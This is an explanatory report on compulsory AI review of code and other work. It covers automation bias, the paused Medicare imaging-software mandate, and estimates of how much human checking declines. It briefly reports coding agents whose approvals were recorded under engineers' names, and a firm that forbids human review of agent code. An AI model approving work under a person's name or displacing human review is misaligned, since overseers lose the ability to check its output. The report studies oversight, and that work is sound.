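# Compulsory AI Review of Work and the Quality of Human Oversight

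## What compulsory AI review is and how it can change human checking

Compulsory AI review is a rule that work must pass a check by an AI system before anyone can release it. Software companies apply it mostly to code, and some now extend it to documents such as incident reports. Hospitals have used an older form for decades, in which software checks a prescription as the doctor enters it. Organisations adopt these rules to let fewer errors through. Whether they succeed depends on what the AI catches and on how the rule affects the people who were already checking. The AI can catch errors while the rule makes human checking worse.

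Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, is a well-documented case. After two global outages in November and December 2025, the company compiled its engineering standards into a rulebook, the Codex, that binds all engineering and product teams. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that AI review enforces the Codex across the whole codebase "without exception". To change the code, an engineer opens a pull request (Cloudflare calls it a "merge request"), which waits for review before it joins the main code. Up to seven AI agents built on language models read the change, each checking for a different class of fault. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates and posts one ranked comment, typically within four minutes. A departure from the Codex triggers an extra review by a person, and a critical fault blocks the change. In its first month the system reported 159,103 possible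 faults on 48,095 pull requests, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A human reviewer who cannot wait can type "break glass" to force approval, which happened on 0.6% of these pull requests.

The rule in this story is the mandate, and the pull request is the work product, meaning the work being checked. AI review is the check, and each fault it reports is a finding; clinicians call the equivalent an alert. Overriding a finding means proceeding despite it, which may be right because findings are sometimes wrong. The reviewer is the person responsible for checking the work, and the machine is the AI reviewer.

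Human oversight means checking by a person who can detect an error, has time to look, and has the authority to change the outcome. Organisations tend to assume that they have it, but a recorded approval proves none of these conditions. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, found that coding agents had made some of the approvals that the platform recorded under engineers' names. One engineer caught a test that passed only "by luck". The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but the platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

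### Three different rules

People use "AI mandate" for at least three kinds of rule, and an auditor who confuses them will look for the wrong evidence. One requires AI to review work, as Cloudflare does. Another requires staff to use AI to produce work. Shopify made effective AI use an expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A third requires a person to review what AI produces. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy does not require an AI reviewer, but it does require the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It also bars AI agents from adding the sign-off line that certifies a contribution.

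The rules affect one another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer in June 2025. The target counted output, but the load on each reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which engineers later reversed or repaired changes stayed flat.

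That last result shows why the number of errors the whole process catches should be measured separately from how well the people in it still check. The company's process held up, judging by the rather crude evidence of reversals and repairs. Its human checking clearly declined, though, and a manager who measured only the errors caught would have missed this.

Cloudflare says its system does not replace human code review, "at least not yet". But the AI reviewer can register an approval on the platform, and Cloudflare's published accounts do not state that a colleague must approve every change. Anyone writing a mandate should specify whether that approval is required.

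### Where the AI sits

A mandate also has to specify when the AI review happens. The earliest option is pre-review, in which the author must run the AI reviewer and deal with its findings before a human reviewer sees the work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. One engineering manager among them asks his whole team to pre-review their work, then repeats the check on the submitted change to see whether they did. Developers rated such a step, whether the author or a tool carries it out, as the most helpful change to the workflow, but the study did not measure whether it improves the result. At Cloudflare, authors can choose to run a local version of the company's AI reviewer.

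Alternatively, the AI can work alongside the human reviewer. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) describes an assistant that reviewed over 90% of the company's pull requests. Its comments appear in the same discussion thread as colleagues' comments, and the code's author decides whether to apply its suggestions. The human reviewer may therefore read the AI's opinion before forming their own.

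Showing the AI's findings only after the reviewer has committed to a view avoids that. The reviewer then goes back to the work if the two disagree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they must decide before seeing it. The drawback is that the reviewer spends effort on faults that a machine could have cleared beforehand.

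AI review can also replace a human reviewer. The software company Camunda normally requires a second person on every pull request, but its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* waives this for low-risk changes that have had an AI review. Low-risk changes include documentation, typing errors and configuration. Camunda excludes anything that affects production, which matters because a faulty configuration file caused Cloudflare's November outage. Newman and colleagues cite a more extreme case, the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of code.

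The same model, producing the same findings, can thus give a human reviewer cleaner work to check, a second opinion, a challenge to a view they have already settled on, or nothing left to check.

### How a mandate can strengthen checking

AI review helps most clearly by catching routine faults. In one of Cloudflare's outages, a program used `.unwrap()`, an instruction that crashes the program when an operation has failed, where it should have handled the error. An AI reviewer that applies the Codex rule against `.unwrap()` can flag each new use outside test code before the change goes in. Cloudflare believes that earlier enforcement would have prevented both outages, though nobody can test this. No engineer could keep every Codex standard in mind. The AI reviewer flagged close to 230,000 departures from the Codex in 2026, almost 16,000 of which held up approval, according to Reimann's *How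 Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*.

A mandate can also free a colleague to ask whether the change solves the right problem, once the AI reviewer has dealt with naming and missing checks for empty values. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

Some of that shift was forced, though, because AI tools had increased the amount of code awaiting review and reviewers could no longer read all of it closely. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because the most overloaded developers were the most likely to use it. Still, 78% of those who used it said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, while 4% said it had made it worse. So AI review may free up reviewers' attention,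 but the longer queue may then take up all of it.

AI review can also prompt a second look at the work. One interviewee opens the change at the line an AI comment refers to and reaches their own conclusion before accepting or rejecting the comment. Even if the comment is wrong, someone has now examined that line with a specific question in mind.

### How it can weaken checking

Most of the harms start with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount other evidence. The idea comes from research on older automation, much of it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a classic definition, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error.

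An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a fault because the automated check did not report it. Cloudflare acknowledges that its AI reviewers struggle with faults that depend on the exact timing of concurrent processes, which are hard to see in the changed lines alone. A colleague who assumes a change has no faults because the AI reported none will miss such a fault, even if they would have caught it without the AI.

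A commission error is acting on an automated finding that is wrong. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments look sensible but make no sense, and that code authors rewrite their code to satisfy them, introducing new problems.

Experts can also be misled by AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that trained pathology experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases.

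Alert fatigue, by contrast, is a problem of too little reliance. After people see many warnings, they respond appropriately to them less often, and the decline persists. Cloudflare's early prototype advised engineers to consider adding error handling to functions that already had it. Engineers who see enough comments like that stop reading them, and then they also miss the one about a security hole. Engineers who learned to ignore a noisy early version may keep ignoring a better one.

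People may also put in less effort simply because another check exists, even before the AI has reported anything. For example, an author might submit an agent's output without reading it carefully because an AI reviewer and a colleague will both check it. The colleague might then skim it, assuming that the author read it carefully and knowing that the AI reviewer has already checked it.

Clinical researchers describe a closely related problem called automation complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. The first condition is a problem for anyone buying an AI reviewer, because a more reliable product can weaken the human check behind it. Among the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked, 46% worried at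 least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

Loss of skill is slower. A junior engineer who spends two years accepting and dismissing AI findings gets little practice at finding faults unprompted, yet is the remaining safeguard when the AI reviewer misses something serious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a clinical study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of AI assistance. For software, the argument is still mostly theoretical. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used blog posts and forum threads to build a causal model. In this model, shallow review leaves reviewers less skilled and less familiar with the code, which makes their next review shallower still. They propose that a team's expertise and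 the way it organises review, rather than AI, determine whether review gets better or worse. Their account is plausible, but they present it as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

### Why the evidence comes from healthcare, and where it fits badly

Much of the best evidence on these mechanisms concerns clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or advice while they order, prescribe or diagnose. Hospitals have used it long enough to have records of which alerts appeared and how clinicians responded, including how often they overrode them. Researchers can also insert a wrong alert into a case with a known right answer and count the resulting errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment published in 2017, found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and that incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study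 outside the laboratory in which clinicians accepted a mistaken automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. Evidence from software development in 2026 relies much more on surveys, activity logs and practitioners' opinions.

The comparison between clinical alerts and AI review is weak in two ways. First, most clinical alerts come from fixed rules, such as a warning when two drugs interact or a dose exceeds a limit. The same order produces the same alert every time, so a clinician can learn what the system covers, whereas a language model's comments can vary between runs. Second, a language model's comments are open-ended and can be partly right, or right but trivial, so someone has to work out what a comment means before judging it. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 53% found AI comments too wordy or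 complex at least half the time.

The other difference is who receives the warning. A typical healthcare alert interrupts the prescriber, who made the decision, knows the patient and can change the order immediately. An AI comment on a pull request often reaches a reviewer who did not do the work and may not know why it was done that way. The author and reviewer can each assume the other will deal with the comment. Healthcare findings about interruption therefore apply best to pre-review, where the author also gets the warning first, and less well to an AI reviewer that comments alongside a human one.

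Newer medical studies narrow the first gap. The pathology experiment used a learned model, rather than fixed rules, to estimate a quantity from an image. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. Automation bias is therefore not limited to fixed-rule software. However, the error and override rates measured in hospitals depend on the particular alerts and the people who received them, so they are not a sound basis for forecasting rates in code review.

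## Deciding whether to make AI review compulsory

An organisation with an AI reviewer can let people run it when they want to, as Cloudflare does with the local version of its tool. It can also run the reviewer on everything by default and let people switch it off. Under a mandate, nobody can release work until the reviewer has checked it, and a stricter mandate also requires someone to respond to the findings.

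The people who use a voluntary tool are those who think they need help, and they are not necessarily the ones making the mistakes. An engineer who is sure that a change is trivial will not ask for a second opinion on it. The main benefit of making review compulsory is that it covers that engineer too. But turning review on by default achieves most of this when the check takes no effort, as when an AI reviewer reads pull requests without being asked. A mandate then adds only the few people who would have switched it off, plus any duty to respond to the review. Where people have to enter information by hand before the software can check anything, a mandate adds more coverage but also takes far more of their time.

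Making review compulsory for everyone is useful only if it leads some of them to make better decisions. In 2014, the US Congress passed a law to improve decisions about medical scans by requiring clinicians to consult software, but Medicare never fully enforced it. The software applied fixed rules, but the difficulties of compelling people to consult it apply more generally.

### The Medicare imaging rule

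Congress wanted patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, to have fewer unnecessary scans. In April 2014 it passed the Protecting Access to Medicare Act, under which a clinician ordering an advanced scan (CT, MRI, PET or other nuclear imaging) for an outpatient would first have to consult approved software. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a web page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure. The clinician, or staff acting for them, would consult the software at the time of the order. The software would compare the order with "appropriate use criteria", guidelines on when a scan is worth doing, and report that the order met the criteria, that it did not, or that no criterion applied.

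Clinicians could order a scan even if the software rated it inappropriate. NARHC's *New Medicare Mandate*, a guide for rural clinics, explained that Medicare would still pay for it. But Medicare would not pay for a scan if nobody had consulted the software. Each year, CMS was also to identify as outliers up to 5% of ordering clinicians, those who followed the criteria least, and require them to get approval before ordering scans. Inpatients and emergencies were exempt, and clinicians could apply for a hardship exemption.

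The Medicare claim had to include proof of the consultation. The ordering clinician would pass a set of codes to whoever performed the scan, who would add them to the claim. If the codes were missing, Medicare would pay for neither the scan nor the radiologist's reading of it, according to Harvard Medical School's *The Protecting Access to Medicare Act* (2019). The rule therefore penalized the radiologist for the ordering clinician's failure, a problem that AuntMinnie's *Legislation and regulations that could affect radiology practices* also points out.

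Consultation was due to begin in January 2017, but CMS instead opened a voluntary period in July 2018. A testing period followed in January 2020, during which CMS paid claims with or without the codes. It extended the testing when COVID-19 arrived and postponed the penalties, first to 2023 at the earliest and then indefinitely. In November 2023, CMS decided to pause the programme and rescind its regulations, effective January 1, 2024.

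The immediate cause was billing. The Act required claims to carry the proof in real time, and CMS concluded that its claims system could not handle this. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* reports that CMS called the requirement an "insurmountable barrier". The agency expected to refuse an extraordinary number of valid claims, which would have delayed or denied care to patients. CMS therefore stopped the program over the requirement meant to prove compliance, before anyone could learn whether full enforcement improved care.

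### The dispute over reviving it

CMS could rescind its own regulations, but only Congress can repeal the statute, and it has not done so. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR), describes the programme as "Paused — Not Repealed". The CMS page, last modified in March 2026, gives no date for a restart.

Radiologists want Congress to fix the law. The Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act would keep the duty to consult but drop the codes on claims and have the software report directly to CMS. Baugh (2026), in *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?*, adds that it would drop the automatic approval requirement for outliers. CMS would instead identify clinicians with low compliance and send Congress a study in 2031 on what to do about them. In summer 2026, three members of the House put the ROOT Act into a wider Medicare payment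 bill, the Patients First Act. About a month later, ACR was still urging its members to recruit co-sponsors. Baugh, a lobbyist who advises an association of imaging managers, had thought the package was unlikely to pass before the November elections but might pass in the weeks after them.

The radiologists argue that the rule leaves clinical judgement alone, because clinicians must consult the criteria but need not follow them. They see it as a lighter alternative to having an insurer approve each scan, and say that over 500 health systems have already built software for consulting such criteria into their records. ITN (2026), an imaging trade publication, reports that they also expect the rule to save Medicare about $2 billion and patients $1.5 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office had not assessed the ROOT Act by June 2026. The college has an interest in the rule, since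 one of the leading products applies the college's criteria.

Cardiologists object mainly to the approved software. In a May 2026 letter published by the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC, 2026), five heart societies asked Congress to drop the revived rule from the draft bill. They support the use of criteria, but in the earlier trial period some cardiologists could not consult their own societies' criteria because the software their hospitals had bought did not include them. The choice of criteria matters because their coverage varies. Among seven organisations that had published criteria for coronary artery disease, the number of clinical scenarios for assessing cardiac symptoms ranged from 6 to 210. ASNC's *Reject Prescriptive Appropriate Use Criteria Legislative Mandate* (2026) goes further, calling for Congress to repeal the programme and for a clinician's simple declaration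 to satisfy any duty to consult.

The cardiologists' complaint also applies to AI review. A company that requires every team to use one AI reviewer also chooses whose standards the reviewer applies, and a specialist team may have better ones. The radiologists' claim about savings, though, depends on whether consulting the software changes what clinicians order.

### Whether forced consultation changes decisions

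CMS had already tested the idea in its Medicare Imaging Demonstration, which ran for two years from October 2011 and covered 12 common types of scan. Practices joined voluntarily and CMS paid their costs, but participating physicians had to consult the software for every such scan. The software rated orders for the first six months without showing anyone the ratings, which gave the evaluators a baseline, and then showed physicians the ratings for the next 18 months.

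CMS's *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress* counted 139,757 orders from 3,916 physicians. The software could rate only 35% of the orders. For the rest, either no guideline existed or the physician's entries did not match one. Physicians would spend two or three minutes entering an order only to learn that it was "not covered by guidelines".

HealthManagement's *How Effective Are Decision Support Systems* summarises an analysis by the research organisation RAND of a slightly smaller set of orders. Among those that the software could rate, the inappropriate share fell from 11.1% to 6.4%. But physicians changed or cancelled only 6.7% of the orders rated inappropriate, which would explain about half a percentage point of the fall, so the rest must have another source. Physicians may have learned which scans the guidelines support, or which entries produce a good rating,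 and CMS raised both possibilities. Some doubtful orders may also have ended up unrated. At some of the five participating organisations, orders became less likely to be appropriate and more likely to be unrated, but a count of only the rated orders would have shown an improvement.

Most of the organisations saw no effect on the number of scans, and physicians at no more than two of them ordered one or two fewer per 100 patients. Physicians reported that ordering a scan took 7.2 minutes, up from 3.9. On these figures, a thousand orders would take about 55 extra hours, and physicians would change or cancel roughly two of them after seeing a rating. This rough calculation leaves out anything physicians learned for later orders, but that is still very little benefit for 55 hours of work.

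Congress passed the Act in April 2014, before these results were available. The demonstration had ended in autumn 2013, and RAND's *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015) announced the journal analysis in June 2015. CMS made no recommendations in its report because the mandate was already law.

Better software produced somewhat better results. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at Aurora Health Care, the largest health system in Wisconsin. From December 2016, a random half of 3,511 clinicians received advice from a product that met the Medicare rule. The software took the requested scan and the reason for it from the existing order form, so nobody had to enter anything twice. If an order scored below 7 out of 9 and a better option existed, a window showed the alternatives. The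 original order stood unless the clinician changed it. Aurora had also stopped clinicians from typing reasons in their own words, which the software could not match to a guideline. As a result, the software left less than a quarter of expensive scans unscored, compared with about two-thirds in the demonstration.

Over the year, clinicians without the advice ordered an average of 17 scans each that would have triggered a window. The advice cut this by 1.1, or about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.1. The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, partly because the suggested alternative was often another expensive scan. The effect lasted all year, with no sign of alert fatigue.

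A fall in low-scoring orders can mean that clinicians chose better or only that they described patients differently. For example, changing "headache" to "thunderclap headache" raised the score of a head CT from 3 to 9. Doyle and colleagues found no evidence of such gaming, though they call their test limited. They did not measure patients' health.

The trial only weakly supports the argument that compulsory review helps by reaching people who would not have asked for it. Clinicians who had ordered the fewest low-scoring scans beforehand cut them by 36%, while those who had ordered the most cut them by 7%. But the 36% cut amounted to a quarter of one scan a year, and the 7% cut to between three and four. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The control group had no software, so the trial measured the effect of unrequested advice. Neither the trial nor the demonstration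 compared a mandate with a voluntary tool.

Other trials also found small or mixed effects. The review *Beyond Imaging Overuse* describes two. In one, the share of appropriate CT and MRI orders rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, with no significant change in how many scans clinicians ordered. The other, MIDAS, found no significant effect on inappropriate requests. In a randomised trial of ankle X-rays, *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, clinicians with the software followed the guideline more closely but also took more X-rays. Doyle and colleagues note that several studies comparing orders before and after installation had reported falls of 50–80% in scans deemed likely to be inappropriate. Hospitals often change other things when they install software, and a before-and-after study can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the software.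 Buyers should be equally wary when a vendor's chart compares defects before and after its AI reviewer was introduced.

### Why proof of consultation is not proof of checking

A Medicare claim with the right codes would have shown that someone had consulted the software, but not that the clinician had read the result, since a member of staff could do the consulting. The software might not have checked anything either. "No criterion applies" counted as a consultation, and ACR told its members that the consultation could often be automatic when the software held no relevant criteria. If coverage had been as poor as in the demonstration, the software could have checked nothing in most of the consultations that Medicare paid for.

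Some employers now count AI use in a similar way. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report from November 2026 that some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) or log a set amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, told the Post that people can use a lot of tokens without creating much value. A report he co-authored found that mandating AI tools may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged and find ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

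These quotas cover AI use in general rather than AI review, and the published account does not measure how often people use AI only to meet them. But someone short of their token quota could paste a long document into the AI reviewer, ask for comments and close the window without reading them. The log would look the same if they had read every comment and fixed three faults. The company that ordered a doubling of merged pull requests made a similar mistake, because people could meet its target while checking less.

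An auditor should give little weight to a report that AI review covered 100% of changes. It is more useful to record how much of the work the AI reviewer could properly assess, which findings led someone to alter the work, and why people overrode the others. These records can still mislead, because some of the alterations may be commission errors, in which someone acted on a wrong finding, so someone has to check whether a sample of them improved the work.

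The nuclear cardiologists' proposal would make this problem worse. A simple declaration takes clinicians less time than entering codes on a claim, but it is even weaker evidence that anyone consulted the criteria.

### What should be in place before a mandate

First, the organisation should know which errors it wants to stop and how common they are. Doyle and colleagues cite estimates that as much as 30% of diagnostic imaging in the United States is unnecessary. But in the demonstration, the software rated only between 7.8% and 18.1% of the orders it could assess as inappropriate at baseline, depending on the organisation. The software could detect a smaller problem than the one that worried Congress. A software company should review its past failures and count how many came from faults that an AI reviewer could have seen in the changed code. If most came from misunderstood requirements,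 a mandate will add work and prevent few of them.

The organisation also needs to test the tool on its own work. One organisation in the demonstration estimated that 20–30% of the guidelines conflicted with its local standards of care, yet it had to program them in anyway. Both studies show a way to find such conflicts in advance, by running the software silently. Aurora's software scored orders for eight months before any clinician saw an alert. An AI reviewer can run on real pull requests in the same way while experienced engineers judge a sample of its findings. They should also look for faults that it missed, because a language model will comment on almost anything and may give no sign that a change is beyond its ability, whereas the Medicare software reported when it had no applicable guideline.

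After that, the organisation can show the findings to a random half of its teams, as Aurora did with its clinicians. If a default that people can turn off brings most of the benefit, there is little reason to make the review compulsory. A mandate is easier to justify when the people who turn the tool off also let through serious faults that it would have caught.

Finally, there must be a way to withdraw the rule. Congress wrote the claims requirement into the statute, so CMS could delay it and eventually rescind its own regulations but could not replace the part that failed. In the almost ten years between the Act and the pause, hospitals bought and installed software to avoid penalties that were never imposed. A company can avoid this by giving its mandate an expiry date and deciding in advance which results would end it early. It should also name someone, preferably not the executive who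 introduced the rule, who can suspend it at once if the AI reviewer starts blocking good work.

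## Estimating what the combined check will catch

An organisation that has counted its past failures can estimate how many faults will get through under a mandate. It should do this separately for each type of fault:

faults missed = D × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

D is the number of faults in the work, a is the share that the AI reviewer catches, and h is the share of the rest that people catch. If there are 100 faults, the AI catches 80, and people catch half of the other 20, then 10 get through. The formula assumes that someone fixes every fault the AI correctly reports. It also leaves out the time people spend reading false findings.

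### A worked example

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 items contain a routine fault, such as a missing error check, and another 40 contain a fault of context or purpose, such as a correct calculation of the wrong tax. The AI catches 90% of the routine faults and 10% of the contextual ones. People working without the AI catch 70% of each kind. These figures are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Routine faults missed | Contextual faults missed | Total missed |
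|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| With AI, h stays at 0.7 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| With AI, h falls to 0.3 | 4.2 | 25.2 | 29.4 |

If people check as carefully as before, the AI cuts the number of missed faults by more than half. If they relax and catch only 30% of what the AI leaves, the total number missed is almost the same as without the AI, but more than twice as many contextual faults get through. In that case, people catch about 13 faults themselves, down from 70 without the AI.

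In the last row, the organisation misses 13.8 fewer routine faults and 13.2 more contextual ones, so it is worse off if the average contextual fault does even 5% more harm than a routine one.

The total can also improve while human checking gets worse. At an h of 0.5, total missed faults fall from 30 to 21, but missed contextual faults rise from 12 to 18.

### How far human checking can fall

People working alone miss a share of faults equal to 1 − old h. With the AI, the share missed is (1 − a) × (1 − h). Setting the two equal and solving for h gives the break-even point:

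h = 1 − (1 − old h)/(1 − a)

The break-even value of h for contextual faults is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 67%. If h drops from 70% to below that, more contextual faults get through than before the organisation bought the AI. For routine faults the break-even value is −2, which means that fewer get through than before even if people stop looking, because the AI alone would miss 6 and people alone missed 18. The value is negative whenever the AI catches a larger share of a fault type than people used to.

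For both types together, the break-even point is about 29%, because the AI leaves 42 faults and 30 can get through before the total gets worse. Anyone watching only the total would therefore notice a problem very late. Reviewers who rightly trust the AI to find missing error checks may also check the tax rule less carefully, even though the AI has no information about it.

The formula simplifies one from reliability engineering. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) develops the fuller version for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. That version also counts faults that the machine reports correctly but the person dismisses. In the example, the AI reports 58 real faults. If people wrongly dismiss a tenth of these, another 5.8 faults get through, and the last row of the table rises from 29.4 to 35.2,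 which is worse than having no AI.

### What AI reviewers miss

A catch rate of 10% for contextual faults may be too high. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three current AI reviewers on changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. The best AI reviewer found 3.9% of them and the worst 1.3%. The scoring was strict, and the AI got no credit for faults that people had missed. But people raised more concerns that require knowledge of the project, such as whether something was missing or out of date, while the AI commented more on formatting.

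Contextual faults also vary widely in how often AI catches them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested five short programs with planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular field. Language models' catch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One program interpolated interest rates by the wrong method, and in all five runs the AI flagged an assumption about sorting but declared the code correct. Five programs are too few to estimate a catch rate for other code, but they show that using one value of a for all contextual faults could be badly wrong.

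A second AI reviewer may not help much. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested language models on code review and found that the types of fault that were hard for one model tended to be hard for most of the others.

### Why h must come from the faults the AI missed

People's overall catch rate is usually too high to use as h, because the faults an AI misses are disproportionately difficult ones, which people tend to miss too.

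Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example, with invented but realistic figures, in which difficult cancers are 10% of the total and readers using the software miss 19% of all cancers. It follows from these figures that difficult cancers make up 39% of those the software misses, and that readers also miss 46% of the cancers the software misses. Using the overall rate would therefore put h at 81%, when the correct value is 54%. Dividing faults into types, as the 1,000-item example does, removes only part of this error, because some faults within each type are harder than others.

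Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) measured the problem in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, using real readers and the pattern-recognition software of the time. They chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately included 20 that the software had missed. Nineteen readers working without the software recalled patients for further tests in 90% of the cancers that it would have marked correctly, but in only 46% of those it would have left unmarked.

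Another 20 readers saw the same cases with the software's marks and recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers. The shared blind spots had already made h low, and relying on the software seems to have lowered it further. But the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the group with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, so some of the gap may be due to weaker readers. About six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those, readers without the software recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers and readers with it recalled 33%, still a large difference.

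### Whether people and AI combine well

In experiments, people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. The formula rules this out because it assumes that people can only add to what the AI catches. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most work on current language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

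In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so people could reject correct answers. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another with the same design, on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. The same pattern held across the meta-analysis, where combining the two gained 0.46 over the better one when people were stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

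That is encouraging for contextual faults, where people are stronger, but worrying for routine faults, where people may dismiss correct findings. However, most of these experiments measured overall accuracy, which also counts false alarms, so we cannot use them to estimate h.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people combine the two sources. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone, with an older machine-learning model's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

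The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their accuracy. The AI's help improved their assessments when it was confident that a disease was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain.

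Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as an independent opinion even though both had read the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but the radiologist becomes more confident anyway. A code reviewer makes the second mistake by taking the AI's approval as separate confirmation when a misleading comment in the code has fooled them both.

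### Results with stronger models

Better models have not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the results closely resemble those of the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

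*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of h with current language models. It collected judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, many of which asked whether an AI system had behaved deceptively or unsafely. Without help, groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. But the raters were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so both were wrong on 22% of all the questions. Using 62.5% as the value of h would have given an estimate of about 13%.

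When raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, that 36.7% fell to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. With Google's Gemini, which helped by splitting questions into smaller parts, the figure fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose slightly. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the help caused these falls. Also, the raters were not specialists, and the questions were ones that models often got wrong. Still, the results match the pattern in the 1,000-item example, where the total hardly changes despite a large loss of human checking.

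Other experiments show that h does not always fall. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and did not change significantly where they were wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and that working with AI helped people even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's help did about 10% better than the people or the model alone, whichever did better. But these people were solving a problem with the AI, whereas a reviewer under a mandate often receives a list of findings on finished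 work and has to notice what the list leaves out.

An experiment in breast screening is closer to review. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. Radiologists may be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. But the AI also raised more false alarms than human first readers did, so the result may partly reflect how easily people dismiss false alarms, which is little evidence of whether they find cancers that the AI missed. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%.

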